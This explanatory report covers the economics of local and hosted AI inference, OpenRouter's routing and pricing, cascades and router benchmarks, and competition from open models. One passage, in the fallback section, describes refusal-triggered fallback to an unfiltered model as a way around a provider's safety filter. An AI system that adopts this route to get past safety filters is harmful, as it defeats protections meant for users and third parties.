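intelligence per watt = share of queries answered correctly ÷ average power in watts

They paired the best local model of each year with a leading chip of the time.

| Year | Model | Chip | Queries answered | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
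| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Most of the gain came from the models, which answered 3.1 times as many queries. The rest came from a 1.7-fold drop in average power, from about 293 watts in 2023 to 171 watts in 2025, calculated by dividing the two columns.

A watt measures how fast a chip uses energy, so a slow chip can score well on accuracy per watt even if the user waits a long time. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits had seven times the accuracy per watt of an M4 Max running the same model. But the iPhone took 37 seconds per query, compared with 3.5, so its advantage in energy per correct answer was only about twofold. It also answered fewer queries correctly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which is the better guide to an electricity bill.

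#### What counted as a correct answer

The chat prompts had no answer key, so the researchers had a language model compare each local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, then a leading open model. They counted the local model's reply as correct if it won or tied. The 71.3 percent therefore does not mean that gpt-oss-120b matched the best closed models on 71.3 percent of requests. Language models used as judges also have biases, and the paper is inconsistent about which model did the judging. The judge is GPT-4o in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If it was Qwen3-235B, it would have been comparing other models' replies with its own.

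The chat results call for caution because gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2 percent, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (89.5) and well above OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 (81.9). Either most chat prompts are too easy to separate good models, or the judge's scores reflected something other than quality. If the prompts are easy, that is good news for local models, since many people's real questions are easy too. On the graduate-level multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong, gpt-oss-120b scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.5.

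Results also varied by subject and type of question. At least one local model gave an acceptable reply to 99 percent of chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but to about 41 percent of reasoning questions in the same field.

#### The 88.7 percent figure

The paper's most prominent result is that local models can handle 88.7 percent of queries. The researchers ran every model on every query and counted a query as answered if any model succeeded. To match that rate, a user would have to know in advance which of the more than 20 models would answer each query correctly.

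Chance alone can make such a score look impressive. Some of the multiple-choice questions have ten options. If 20 models guessed at random, the probability that at least one hit the right option would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so 20 models that knew nothing would "handle" 88 percent of these questions. Real models mostly don't guess at random, and they have different strengths that a good router could use. But the figure is an upper limit on what choosing among them could achieve. The researchers acknowledge the effect when they explain why their local models, picked this way, beat the best of three closed models on three of the four sets of queries. The 71.3 percent for a single model is closer to what a user with one suitable computer would have experienced in 2025.

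#### The data centre's lead in efficiency

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on local and data-centre chips, one query at a time, the B200 had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule. A chip from the AI hardware company SambaNova had up to 7.4 times the accuracy per joule.

These figures understate the lead, because a data centre normally processes many queries at once. With 64 queries in a batch, the energy the B200 used per query on the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. For gpt-oss-120b, combining the paper's separate measurements gives the batched B200 about 31 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max. The measurements cover only the AI chips, but cooling and other equipment are unlikely to close a gap of that size. Moving a given model from a busy data centre to people's desks would therefore use more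 electricity.

#### Longer tasks

An appendix extends the study to 245 multi-step tasks that involve using tools, of which 165 were general research tasks and 80 were command-line tasks. The open model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of the command-line tasks on an M4 Max and 39.7 percent on a server with eight H100s. It completed 14.2 percent of the research tasks on the M4 Max and 16.4 percent on the server. With so few tasks, differences of two points could easily be due to chance.

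The Mac took about eleven times as long and used two to three times as much energy. But it had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt on the command-line jobs, because the server draws much more power while running. This reverses the result for single queries and is another reason to prefer joules to watts as the measure.

The researchers describe the appendix as a sanity check. It compares the same open models on two kinds of hardware, and suggests that running an agent locally makes it slower but otherwise little worse. It doesn't compare local agents with closed ones. Amazon's private tests give little reason to expect local agents to keep up, because even the largest open models fell far behind on long tasks.

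#### Splitting the work

Users can run some queries on their own hardware and send the rest to a data centre. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, sending each either to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on an Nvidia H200 in a data centre. A router that made no mistakes would send the small models every query they could answer, which was 80.7 percent of the total. This would cut energy use by 80.4 percent and cost by 73.8 percent compared with sending everything to the large model. With a router that was right 80 percent of the time, the savings were 64.3 percent in energy, 61.8 percent in computation and 59.0 percent in cost.

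The second set of savings is almost exactly 80 percent of the first because the simulation assumed that every routing mistake sent the query to the large model. These mistakes wasted money but never made an answer worse. A real router also sends some hard questions to models that get them wrong.

Most of the savings come from using smaller models, as the researchers point out, and a data centre can run small models too. The simulation uses hosts' prices per token from August 2025, sets the smallest model's price at zero, and excludes the cost of buying Macs. It provides good evidence against sending easy questions to a large model, but little evidence about whether the small model should run at home.

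### When the hardware pays for itself

Notebookcheck's *Apple releases new Mac Studio globally with 256 GB RAM* put the August 2026 price of an M5 Max Mac Studio suitable for running gpt-oss-120b at $5,099, made up of $3,099 for the computer and $2,000 for 128 GB of memory. A user can instead buy the same model's tokens from a host. In May 2026, OpenRouter listed one host at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, and another at $0.09 and $0.36. If requests contain three input tokens for each output token, a million output tokens and their input cost $0.25 + 3 × $0.05 = $0.40 at the cheaper host.

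The Mac also uses electricity. Assume that the M5 Max writes 84 tokens per second, which is the M4 Max's 75 plus 12 percent for the extra bandwidth. A million tokens then take 3.3 hours. At 171 watts and 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, they cost about 10 cents, so the owner saves 30 cents per million. The Mac has paid for itself after

$5,099 ÷ $0.30 ≈ 17,000 million output tokens

If the Mac generated text day and night, it would produce about 2,650 million tokens a year and need 6.4 years. This calculation favours the Mac because it ignores the time spent reading prompts.

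The result depends on utilisation, the share of time that a machine is busy, so the table compares constant use with two hours a day. It includes Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon, at the prices of $4 and $20 that took effect on 1 December, as a comparison for anyone who would otherwise pay for a leading model.

| Alternative to the Mac | Price per million output tokens, with input | Break-even, constant use | Break-even, two hours a day |
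|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, cheaper host | $0.40 | 6.4 years | 77 years |
| gpt-oss-120b, dearer host | $0.63 | 3.6 years | 44 years |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $32.00 | 22 days | 9 months |

If gpt-oss-120b is good enough for the work, running it on the Mac is cheaper than using Gemini. Buying it from a host for 40 cents saves nearly as much, and the user doesn't have to own the hardware. The host in OpenRouter's listing was also faster than the Mac, at 203 tokens per second.

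People who already own a suitable computer pay only for electricity when they run the model locally. At two hours of writing a day, they would save only about $66 a year compared with using the cheaper host. Privacy and permanence are better reasons than saving money to run this model at home.

Hardware has become more expensive while hosted inference has become cheaper. Saad-Falcon and colleagues recorded OpenRouter prices for gpt-oss-120b of $0.15 and $0.60 in August 2025. At those prices, the same mix of tokens cost $1.05, and the cheapest price in May 2026 was 62 percent lower. Over roughly the same period, the price of the cheapest Mac Studio rose from $1,999 to $2,499, RedShark News (2026) reported. Thurrott's *Apple’s Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max* attributes the increase to a shortage of memory and storage.

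An organisation's cost per token on its own server depends on how heavily it uses the hardware. SemiAnalysis estimates that a fully used H100 runs gpt-oss-120b for $0.036 per million tokens, counting input and output together. If the chip is busy only a fraction u of the time, the cost is about $0.036 ÷ u. OpenRouter's cheaper host charges an average of $0.072 per million tokens when there are eight input tokens for each output token. The organisation matches that price at 50 percent utilisation, excluding staff costs. At 10 percent, its tokens cost five times as much as the host's.

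Newer chips lower the break-even threshold. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* puts the B200 at $0.011, which would bring the threshold down to about 15 percent. But an H100 at full load processes 32 million tokens an hour, and few organisations have that much work, especially at night. A host can keep its chips busy and its batches full by combining requests from many customers in different time zones, an advantage of scale that would exist even if every model were open.

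### What the largest open models need

The strongest open models are far too large for a single desktop. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, plus two that are always used. At 4 bits, the formula gives 1,400 GB for the weights, and the published files take up 1,560 GB, about twelve times the memory of an M4 Max. The chips have to read about 52 GB of weights for every token, more than for the dense 70-billion-parameter model. The card's page on Dell's hub lists only one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips.

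Estimates of the minimum hardware vary with the purpose:

- The deployment guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, asks for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X, and for several such servers to handle real production traffic.
- Lambda, which rents out servers, spread a single copy of the model over 16 chips.
- A user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two servers with eight H200s each. The weights alone filled about 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB, and one of the two programs the user tried failed because of a memory bug.
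- Moonshot, in the launch announcement Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends connecting 64 or more chips.

Eight to sixteen chips are enough to hold the model and answer some requests. Moonshot's figure is for serving the model efficiently to many people. A larger group of closely connected chips can exchange data between experts faster and process larger batches.

Apple's Mac Studio is a cheaper option. The M5 Ultra version can have up to 512 GB of memory, and Apple says owners can connect several to load the largest open models. Four would have more than enough memory for K3. Notebookcheck listed no price for the 512 GB version, but a machine with 256 GB costs at least $9,499, so four with 512 GB would presumably cost well over $38,000. If the machines worked in turn, each on its own quarter of the layers, each machine's memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second would limit them to 23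 tokens per second. Apple reports that four machines working together can be up to three times as fast as one. A wealthy enthusiast or a small law firm could run K3 this way, slowly and for a few people at a time.

Most organisations must choose between renting data-centre chips and paying a host. SemiAnalysis's figures for the H100 imply a cost of about $1.16 per chip per hour. At that rate, which is probably too low for the newer H200, sixteen chips would cost $163,000 a year. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so three million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $24. With that ratio of input to output, an organisation would need to generate about 6.8 billion output tokens a year, an average of 215 per second, before renting the chips became cheaper. Moonshot's discount for recently processed input would raise that threshold. A large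 software company might reach it. Smaller customers who want to leave Moonshot's service but keep using K3 will mostly have to buy tokens from another host.

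## How routers choose among models and hosts

Customers who cannot run a large model themselves can avoid relying on one host if they can switch quickly to another. Routers exist partly to make switching quick, though people use the term "router" for three different things.

### Gateways, marketplaces and learned routers

A gateway is a program that an organisation runs on its own servers, between its applications and the models it pays for. With LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, the organisation opens its own account with each supplier, lists the models and access keys in a configuration file, and writes rules for handling failures. How independent this makes the organisation depends on which suppliers it lists. An example in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* sends requests to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when GPT-6 Luna fails. Both models in the example run on Microsoft's Azure, so the rule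 would help if one ran out of capacity, but not if Microsoft or OpenAI changed its terms.

A marketplace such as OpenRouter resells access to models. With one account and one bill, a customer can use more than 400 models on more than 60 hosts without a contract with any of them. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund distinguishes marketplaces from public gateways like Vercel's and from gateways like Kong's that run behind a company's firewall.

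A learned router picks a model for each query using data on how models have performed. It can be part of a gateway, as with LiteLLM's add-on Auto Router, or part of a marketplace, as with OpenRouter's Auto Router. But customers often choose the model themselves. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter's requests as running on a model the user selected, which leaves the marketplace to choose the host.

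Some providers also route requests among their own models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI built a router into GPT-5. This may save money or time, but it gives the user no independence from OpenAI, which owns every model the router can choose. A router from another company can have the same limitation. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial routers, and the one from Nadir chose only among Anthropic's Claude models.

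### A request's path through OpenRouter

To have Kimi K3 summarise a contract, an application sends the text to OpenRouter's address in OpenAI's format, along with an access key and the model's name. The programmer can also list several models in order of preference, or enter the Auto Router's name to let OpenRouter choose.

OpenRouter then excludes hosts that don't meet the customer's conditions. Customers can cap the price, rule out particular hosts, or accept only certain levels of quantization. They can also refuse hosts that store requests and may train on them. OpenRouter allows such hosts by default, so a law firm would have to change the setting to keep its contracts from them. A stricter setting excludes all hosts that retain requests, except that, depending on the account's other settings, it may still allow those that keep them to prevent abuse. Customers who need their data to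 stay in the EU must buy a business or enterprise plan.

Next, OpenRouter chooses among the remaining hosts. Until recently it used a simple rule, which OpenRouter described in June 2026. Among hosts without recent outages, it favoured cheap ones in proportion to the inverse square of their price p:

chance of trying host i first = (1/pᵢ²) ÷ (1/p₁² + 1/p₂² + … + 1/pₙ²)

If three hosts charged $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, they would receive about 73, 18 and 8 percent of the requests. If the cheapest host doubled its price to $2, its share would fall to 41 percent, even if no customer noticed the increase.

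OpenRouter's current rule compares what a good response would cost at each host, taking into account the price after discounts, speed, reliability, spare capacity, and whether the model's calls to outside tools are correctly formatted. It then picks a host at random, with most of the traffic going to hosts close to the best. A fast host can now charge more than a slow one and still win requests, but a host that becomes slow or unreliable loses traffic within minutes. This puts pressure on the hosts of open-weight models like K3, but does not restrain the provider of a closed model that has only one host.

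If the chosen host fails, OpenRouter tries another. According to OpenRouter, a second host can solve an outage or a lack of capacity, but a text too long for the model or a refusal by its content filter calls for a second model. If the customer has listed one, OpenRouter sends the request there. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* confirms that refusals trigger this switch by default, and the company suggests trying an unfiltered model after a refusal. The feature that protects customers from outages therefore also helps them get around a provider's safety filter. It cannot protect them from a failure of OpenRouter itself, such as the database fault in August 2025 that took the whole service down for about 50 minutes.

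The customer pays for the model that answers, at that host's price, and nothing for failed attempts. OpenRouter earns most of its money from a fee on prepaid credit. OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists the fee as 5.5 percent on the standard plan and 8 percent on the business plan, so $1,000 of credit costs an extra $55 or $80. Customers can also connect their own accounts with providers, which then bill them directly. OpenRouter charges nothing for the first $25,000 of such use each month and 5 percent after that, so a company using $60,000 a month would pay OpenRouter $1,750. In August 2026, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) promised that only the user's interests would determine its routing.

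When a provider raises a model's price, OpenRouter keeps sending requests to that provider and charges the customer the new rate. Customers who have set a maximum price get an error instead, as do customers who request a model that no host offers any more. OpenRouter makes it easy to leave a provider, but the customer still needs another model that is good enough.

### Cascades

Learned routers are meant to reserve expensive models for the requests that need them. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) proposed a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a scorer estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Under the standard rule, as given in *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), the user receives the answer if its score reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise the request goes to the next, stronger model.

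With two models, and ignoring the cost of the scorer, the expected cost is

cost per request = cheap call + (1 − share accepted) × strong call

Suppose a call to the cheap model costs $0.20, a call to the strong model costs $5, and the scorer accepts 70 percent of the cheap model's answers. The other 30 percent of queries also go to the strong model, so the expected cost per query is $0.20 + 0.30 × $5 = $1.70, or 66 percent less than using the strong model every time.

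The formula doesn't measure quality, which depends on which answers the scorer accepts. Suppose the cheap model answers 700 of 1,000 requests correctly, and the strong model answers those 700 and 200 of the others correctly, for a total of 900. A perfect scorer would accept exactly the cheap model's 700 correct answers, and the cascade would match the strong model's 90 percent accuracy.

If the scorer still accepts 700 answers but 70 of them are wrong, it also rejects 70 right answers. Those false rejections cost money but don't lower quality, because the strong model answers the same requests correctly. The 70 false acceptances lower quality because those requests never reach the strong model, which would have answered about 47 of them correctly.

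| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 90.0% | $1.70 |
| Makes some mistakes | 70 | 85.3% | $1.70 |
| Accepts at random | 210 | 76.0% | $1.70 |

The bill is the same in all three cases, so an operator who watches only costs would not notice the difference. A higher threshold normally reduces false acceptances but sends more requests to the strong model. If the scorer accepted only half the answers, the cost would rise to $2.70. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that users receive wrongly accepted answers without warning. Some operators retrain the cheap model on the requests the scorer rejected. That training never includes the wrongly accepted answers, so the cheap model can keep making the same mistakes.

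Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that FrugalGPT could match the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98 percent lower cost. By the formula above, cheap models would have to handle at least 98 percent of requests to save that much, assuming every call to the strong model costs the same. They could plausibly do so on a narrow, repetitive task, but the figure is a poor guide to savings on mixed work. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested FrugalGPT on ten harder datasets with recent models and found that it had difficulty saving money without falling below the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model.

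Cascades can still improve accuracy. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) chose models from a pool of eight, set escalation thresholds, and tested the resulting cascades on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over selecting a single model. In simulations, adding a third or later model helped on four of the five benchmarks, but only when the scorer was good at telling the current model's right answers from its wrong ones.

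### Predicting which model will do

A predictive router chooses before any model has answered. *RouteLLM* (2024) made the approach well known. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), its developers used 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' replies and vote for the better one, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. From these the router learns to estimate the probability that the strong model's reply to a query q would win. It then applies a threshold α:

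use the strong model if P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α

With the threshold α at 0.6, a request to check a proof might score 0.8 and go to the strong model, while a request to shorten an email might score 0.3 and go to the cheap one. Raising α saves money but increases the risk of a poor answer.

Each request incurs the cost of only one answer. If the router sends 70 percent of requests to the cheap model, the cost at the earlier prices is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 5 = $1.64, six cents less than the cascade, and users don't wait for an answer that the scorer then rejects. But the router must choose a model from the question alone.

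OpenRouter's Auto Router is more elaborate. OpenRouter says a fast model rates eleven aspects of each request, including the kind of task and its difficulty. The router combines these ratings with current prices and benchmark results to choose a model and how much reasoning it should do before answering. The customer pays only the chosen model's normal price.

### How well learned routers work

Choosing well could in principle improve accuracy a great deal, because different models fail on different questions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and compared them with an oracle, a hypothetical router that picks a model with a right answer whenever there is one. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the best, which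 was also one of the simplest, looks up the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

Luck can inflate an oracle's score, including the 88.7 percent figure for local models. Lu and colleagues checked for this on one benchmark by having each model answer ten times and counting the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so luck explains little of the gap on that benchmark.

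Their explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, and seldom learn which one will answer a particular question correctly. On the same benchmark, the 14 percent of questions that at most three of the nine models answered correctly accounted for about 65 percent of the gap. Training on more than ten times as many questions, with larger networks to read them and further fine-tuning, raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points.

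Customers care more about whether a router beats a single good model than about how it compares with the oracle. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. OpenRouter's Auto Router at the time was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models.

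In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a weighted coin flip that sent each question to either Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They set the weights so that the coin flip cost the same on average as the router being tested. On 800 questions, from coding to office work, no router beat the coin flip. vLLM's router, which the researchers had fitted to their own training data, was 1.0 point behind, too small a difference to rule out chance. OpenRouter's Auto Router was 3.3 to 5.5 points behind, and Orca's was 10.5 points behind.

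The coin flip had some advantage, since the researchers had tested 26 models and knew which two made a good pair. But the routers still lost when the researchers restricted the coin flip to models that each router could use. The test covered only single questions, not conversations or long tasks. OpenRouter has changed its cost settings since then, so the current Auto Router may perform differently.

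Wang and colleagues blame the way developers measure success. Routers compete to get the most right answers for a given budget, and the hardest questions are a poor use of that budget. In a standard statistical model of tests, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gain from using a strong model instead of a weak one is therefore

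gain = σ(θ_strong − d) − σ(θ_weak − d)

If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak model 0, using the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer by 46 percentage points at difficulty 1 but only 4 points at difficulty 5, where both models usually fail. A router that maximises its score will send the first question to the strong model and the second to the weak one to save money. That makes sense for a company answering thousands of routine questions, but it is bad for someone with one very hard question who would gladly pay for the better chance.

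A router scores better on the same measure if it sends questions with short answers to strong models, because short answers cost less. In the researchers' tests, sending the strong model the fifth of questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5 percent as much as sending it the hardest fifth, and the resulting accuracy was within 1.6 points. Five of the 14 commercial settings tended to use cheaper models for questions with longer answers, which are usually harder.

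The researchers then built a router that did send harder questions to the stronger model, but it also failed to beat the coin flip. They conclude that a router can add little when the two models are well chosen. This is fairly good news for customers who want independence, because much of the benefit comes from having access to competing providers' models, here Google's and Anthropic's. A simple gateway or marketplace account provides that access without a clever selection algorithm.

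Routers seem to do better when they have more information than the question alone. *Scrouting* (2026), a study of coding agents, tested learned routers on the published results of three benchmarks and found that none reliably beat always using the strongest model. Stronger models solved nearly everything that weaker ones did, so mixing them could add little accuracy. The study then had a small model inspect the code before the router chose. This system solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model solved 158 at $1.27. In a smaller test of its own product, LiteLLM found that its router and Claude Opus 5 each solved 16 of 21 command-line tasks, and the router cost 27 percent less.

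### What a common interface does not make portable

Changing a model's name in a request takes seconds, but getting the new model to do the same work can take much longer. Instructions that a team has refined for months may compensate for one model's tendencies, such as writing too much or skipping steps. Another model may follow them too literally or need different ones. LiteLLM advises customers to try some of their application's tasks and compare answers and costs before switching traffic to its router. With a common interface, teams avoid most of the reprogramming when they switch models but still have to do most of this testing.

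Long conversations are also expensive to move. A host can store a conversation's context and charge less when the next request begins with the same text, but another host or model has to process all of it again. If stored text costs a tenth of a normal price of $4 per million tokens, continuing a 100,000-token conversation costs 4 cents for the old text at the current host and 40 cents at a new one with the same prices. OpenRouter therefore keeps a conversation with one host while the stored text is available, and its Auto Router changes models only when the expected gain justifies the extra cost.

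If an agent switches models halfway through a task, the first model's reasoning may not carry over at all, because providers of closed models often hide the full reasoning or return it in a form that only their own service can read. The new model receives the visible messages and tool results, but may have to work out again why the first model rejected an approach.

Settings and tools don't always work the same way across models and hosts. If no host of a model supports a requested output format, OpenRouter by default ignores the setting and sends the request anyway, so a program that expects a structured table could receive prose. Customers can require hosts that support every setting, but this leaves fewer to choose from. Some experimental Claude features need instructions specific to Anthropic. When customers use Anthropic's request format, OpenRouter also rejects fallback entries that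 have their own reasoning settings. Even hosts of the same model can differ in how well they handle tool calls, so OpenRouter continuously tests hosts on simulated airline customer service using *τ²-Bench*.

Agent software combines these difficulties. A coding agent may depend on one model's way of editing files, its tool format and its ability to keep track of a long task. A small difference in any of these can matter over hundreds of steps, so a team that switches models may have to retest whole tasks. The agent may also come with a subscription that a router cannot transfer. In April 2026, people who ran OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude plan could switch it to another model, but they could not transfer the flat rate.

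An enterprise contract with one provider doesn't cover requests that a router sends to another. A bank that has negotiated a discount and promises about confidentiality and where its data goes can keep those terms on OpenRouter by connecting its own account with that provider. To prevent requests from falling back to a company outside the contract, it can limit OpenRouter to approved hosts and turn off other fallbacks, but then an outage at those hosts stops its application. If the bank needs processing to stay within the EU, it also cannot use the Auto Router, which OpenRouter offers only in its global region.

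## Whether the option to leave restrains the large providers

The option to leave a provider can protect customers who never use it. If a provider expects a price increase to drive many customers to other models, it may decide against the increase, and customers who have never heard of a router benefit too. The argument that open models and routers restrain the large providers has three premises:

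- Other models can do the customers' work about as well.
- Customers can move to those models cheaply.
- Providers know this and hold back on prices and terms.

A fairly small group of customers who can leave can protect the rest from a price increase, but only if everyone pays the same price. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who each pay $100 a month, and it considers charging $110. If 200 of them would leave, its revenue would fall from $100,000 to $88,000. If only 50 would leave, its revenue would rise to $104,500. It would break even if about 91 customers, or 9 percent, left, ignoring what it saves by serving fewer people. A provider that negotiates separate contracts could raise prices just for the customers who cannot leave.

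### Contestable markets, exit and voice

In 1982 the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out a theory of contestable markets, which explains how the threat of competition alone could restrain a monopolist. A market is perfectly contestable if a newcomer can produce as cheaply as the established firm, can win customers before that firm cuts its price, and can leave without losing its investment. If the monopolist charges much more than its costs, a newcomer can enter, take some of the profit, and leave when the price falls. To prevent this, the monopolist has to keep its price close to its average cost. Airline routes were an early example, since an airline that gives up a route can fly the plane somewhere else.

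Training a leading model is harder to undo because it is a sunk cost: the developer cannot get the money back if the model fails. Suppose an established provider charges $10 per million tokens that cost it $2 to produce. A newcomer with the same production cost could train an equally good model for $1 billion and expects to sell 200 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. At $10, it would earn $8 per million tokens, or $1.6 billion in total, which more than covers the training. But once the newcomer has spent the $1 billion, the established provider can cut its price to $4. The newcomer has to match that price, so it earns only $400 million and loses $600 million overall. A newcomer that foresees this will stay out, and the provider can keep charging $10.

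A host of open-weight models avoids this problem because someone else has paid for the training. It can download the weights, rent chips by the month, and stop if hosting becomes unprofitable. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 hosts competing to serve the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had five listings there, from Anthropic and its cloud partners, all at the same price. Open weights therefore make hosting close to a perfectly contestable market, at least where the licence doesn't require larger hosts to reach an agreement with the developer. They restrain a closed provider only if its customers would accept an open model instead.

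Customers can also put pressure on a company by complaining. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this "voice" and called taking one's business elsewhere "exit". A company has more reason to heed a complaint from a customer who could leave. But Hirschman saw that easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and they would have complained most effectively. In AI, they may be the programmers who already know how to use a router.

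Hirschman also described markets in which every firm disappoints its customers in the same way. The firms then exchange unhappy customers, and none loses enough business to change. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all charged more for their new models in spring 2026, customers who moved between them were in roughly this position, unless an open model was good enough for their work.

### What customers chose in 2025

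Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and earned about 96 percent of the revenue. Weighted by usage, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The difference in quality was much smaller, with open models scoring 89.6 percent as high as closed ones on a set of graduate-level science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025.

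Nagle and Yue also describe closed models as six times as expensive, which doesn't match the two prices, since 1.86 ÷ 0.23 is about 8. The sixfold figure comes from a different calculation. They compared prices in each week of the study and found that open models cost an average of 15.66 percent as much as closed ones, which makes closed models about 6.4 times as expensive. An average of weekly ratios need not equal the ratio of two averages over the summer. The shares of tokens and revenue provide a rough check. Open models had 20.67 percent of the tokens and 4.18 percent of the revenue, so their revenue per token relative to closed models was

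(4.18 ÷ 20.67) ÷ (95.82 ÷ 79.33) ≈ 0.17

or about a sixth. The revenue includes output tokens, while the quoted prices are for input only, so an exact match would be surprising. It is safest to say that closed models cost six to eight times as much.

Many customers paid more for a model that scored lower. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and answered 67 percent of the science questions correctly, while the open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and answered 75 percent. Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if all such customers switched. For each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark than each closed model, and moved all of the closed model's usage to it. Total spending fell by a median of 70.6 percent. They then applied this percentage to an estimate of the whole market for inference in 2025:

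0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

Other estimates of the market's size, and other rules for choosing the replacement, gave savings of between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

The simulation multiplies each closed model's tokens by the difference in price and leaves out the cost of switching. OpenRouter's data cannot show how long a team would spend rewriting its instructions and retesting its software. Nagle acknowledged this to Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* and said switching costs vary greatly between users. These costs could easily outweigh the savings. A team that spends $10,000 a month on a closed model would save about $7,000 a month by switching. If the move takes $60,000 of staff time and the team expects to replace the new model after six months, the staff time works out to $10,000 a month, which is more than the team saves.

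The $24.8 billion is therefore better understood as a measure of everything that kept customers with closed models. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, qualities that benchmarks miss, the security of having a large supplier to sue, worries about Chinese models, and ignorance of the alternatives. They could not separate these causes. Customers who don't know about cheaper models may learn about them, but better information won't lead customers with good reasons to stay to switch.

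Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models disappeared, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more in total, partly because closed providers also sell cheap small models. But this estimate holds the prices of closed models fixed, so it leaves out any savings for closed providers' customers if competition from open models keeps those prices down. Nagle and Yue think it probably does, but they didn't test for it.

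### How customers respond to price

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, came closer to a test. It used OpenRouter data from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026 to estimate how customers respond when relative prices change. The prices of individual models rarely changed, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models or its cheapest ones. A product's average price changes when the provider adds a model or when customers shift between the models in it.

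Lisk's main measure was cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for one product when another's price rises by one percent. It averaged 0.126 between products of the same type (both open or both closed) and 0.008 between an open product and a closed one. A 10 percent price increase on one closed product would therefore raise usage of another closed product by about 1.3 percent, and usage of an open one by less than 0.1 percent. On these figures, closed providers faced much stronger competition from one another than from open models.

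The large providers also had room to charge more. Lisk estimated that a 10 percent price increase reduced a product's own usage by about 7.8 percent, so its revenue would rise slightly (1.10 × 0.922 = 1.014). Lisk suggests that providers may have kept prices below the most profitable level to attract customers who would later find it hard to leave. That would hold prices down, but perhaps only temporarily.

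These estimates depend on an assumption about people who use none of the 20 products, because OpenRouter's data don't include them. Lisk assumed that this outside usage was as large as the usage in the data. With outside usage half as large, a 10 percent price increase cut a product's usage by 11 percent, so the increase would reduce revenue. With outside usage twice as large, the model failed, implying that demand rises with price. The contrast between same-type and cross-type switching barely changed when outside usage was assumed to be half as large, so it is more credible than the estimate of price sensitivity.

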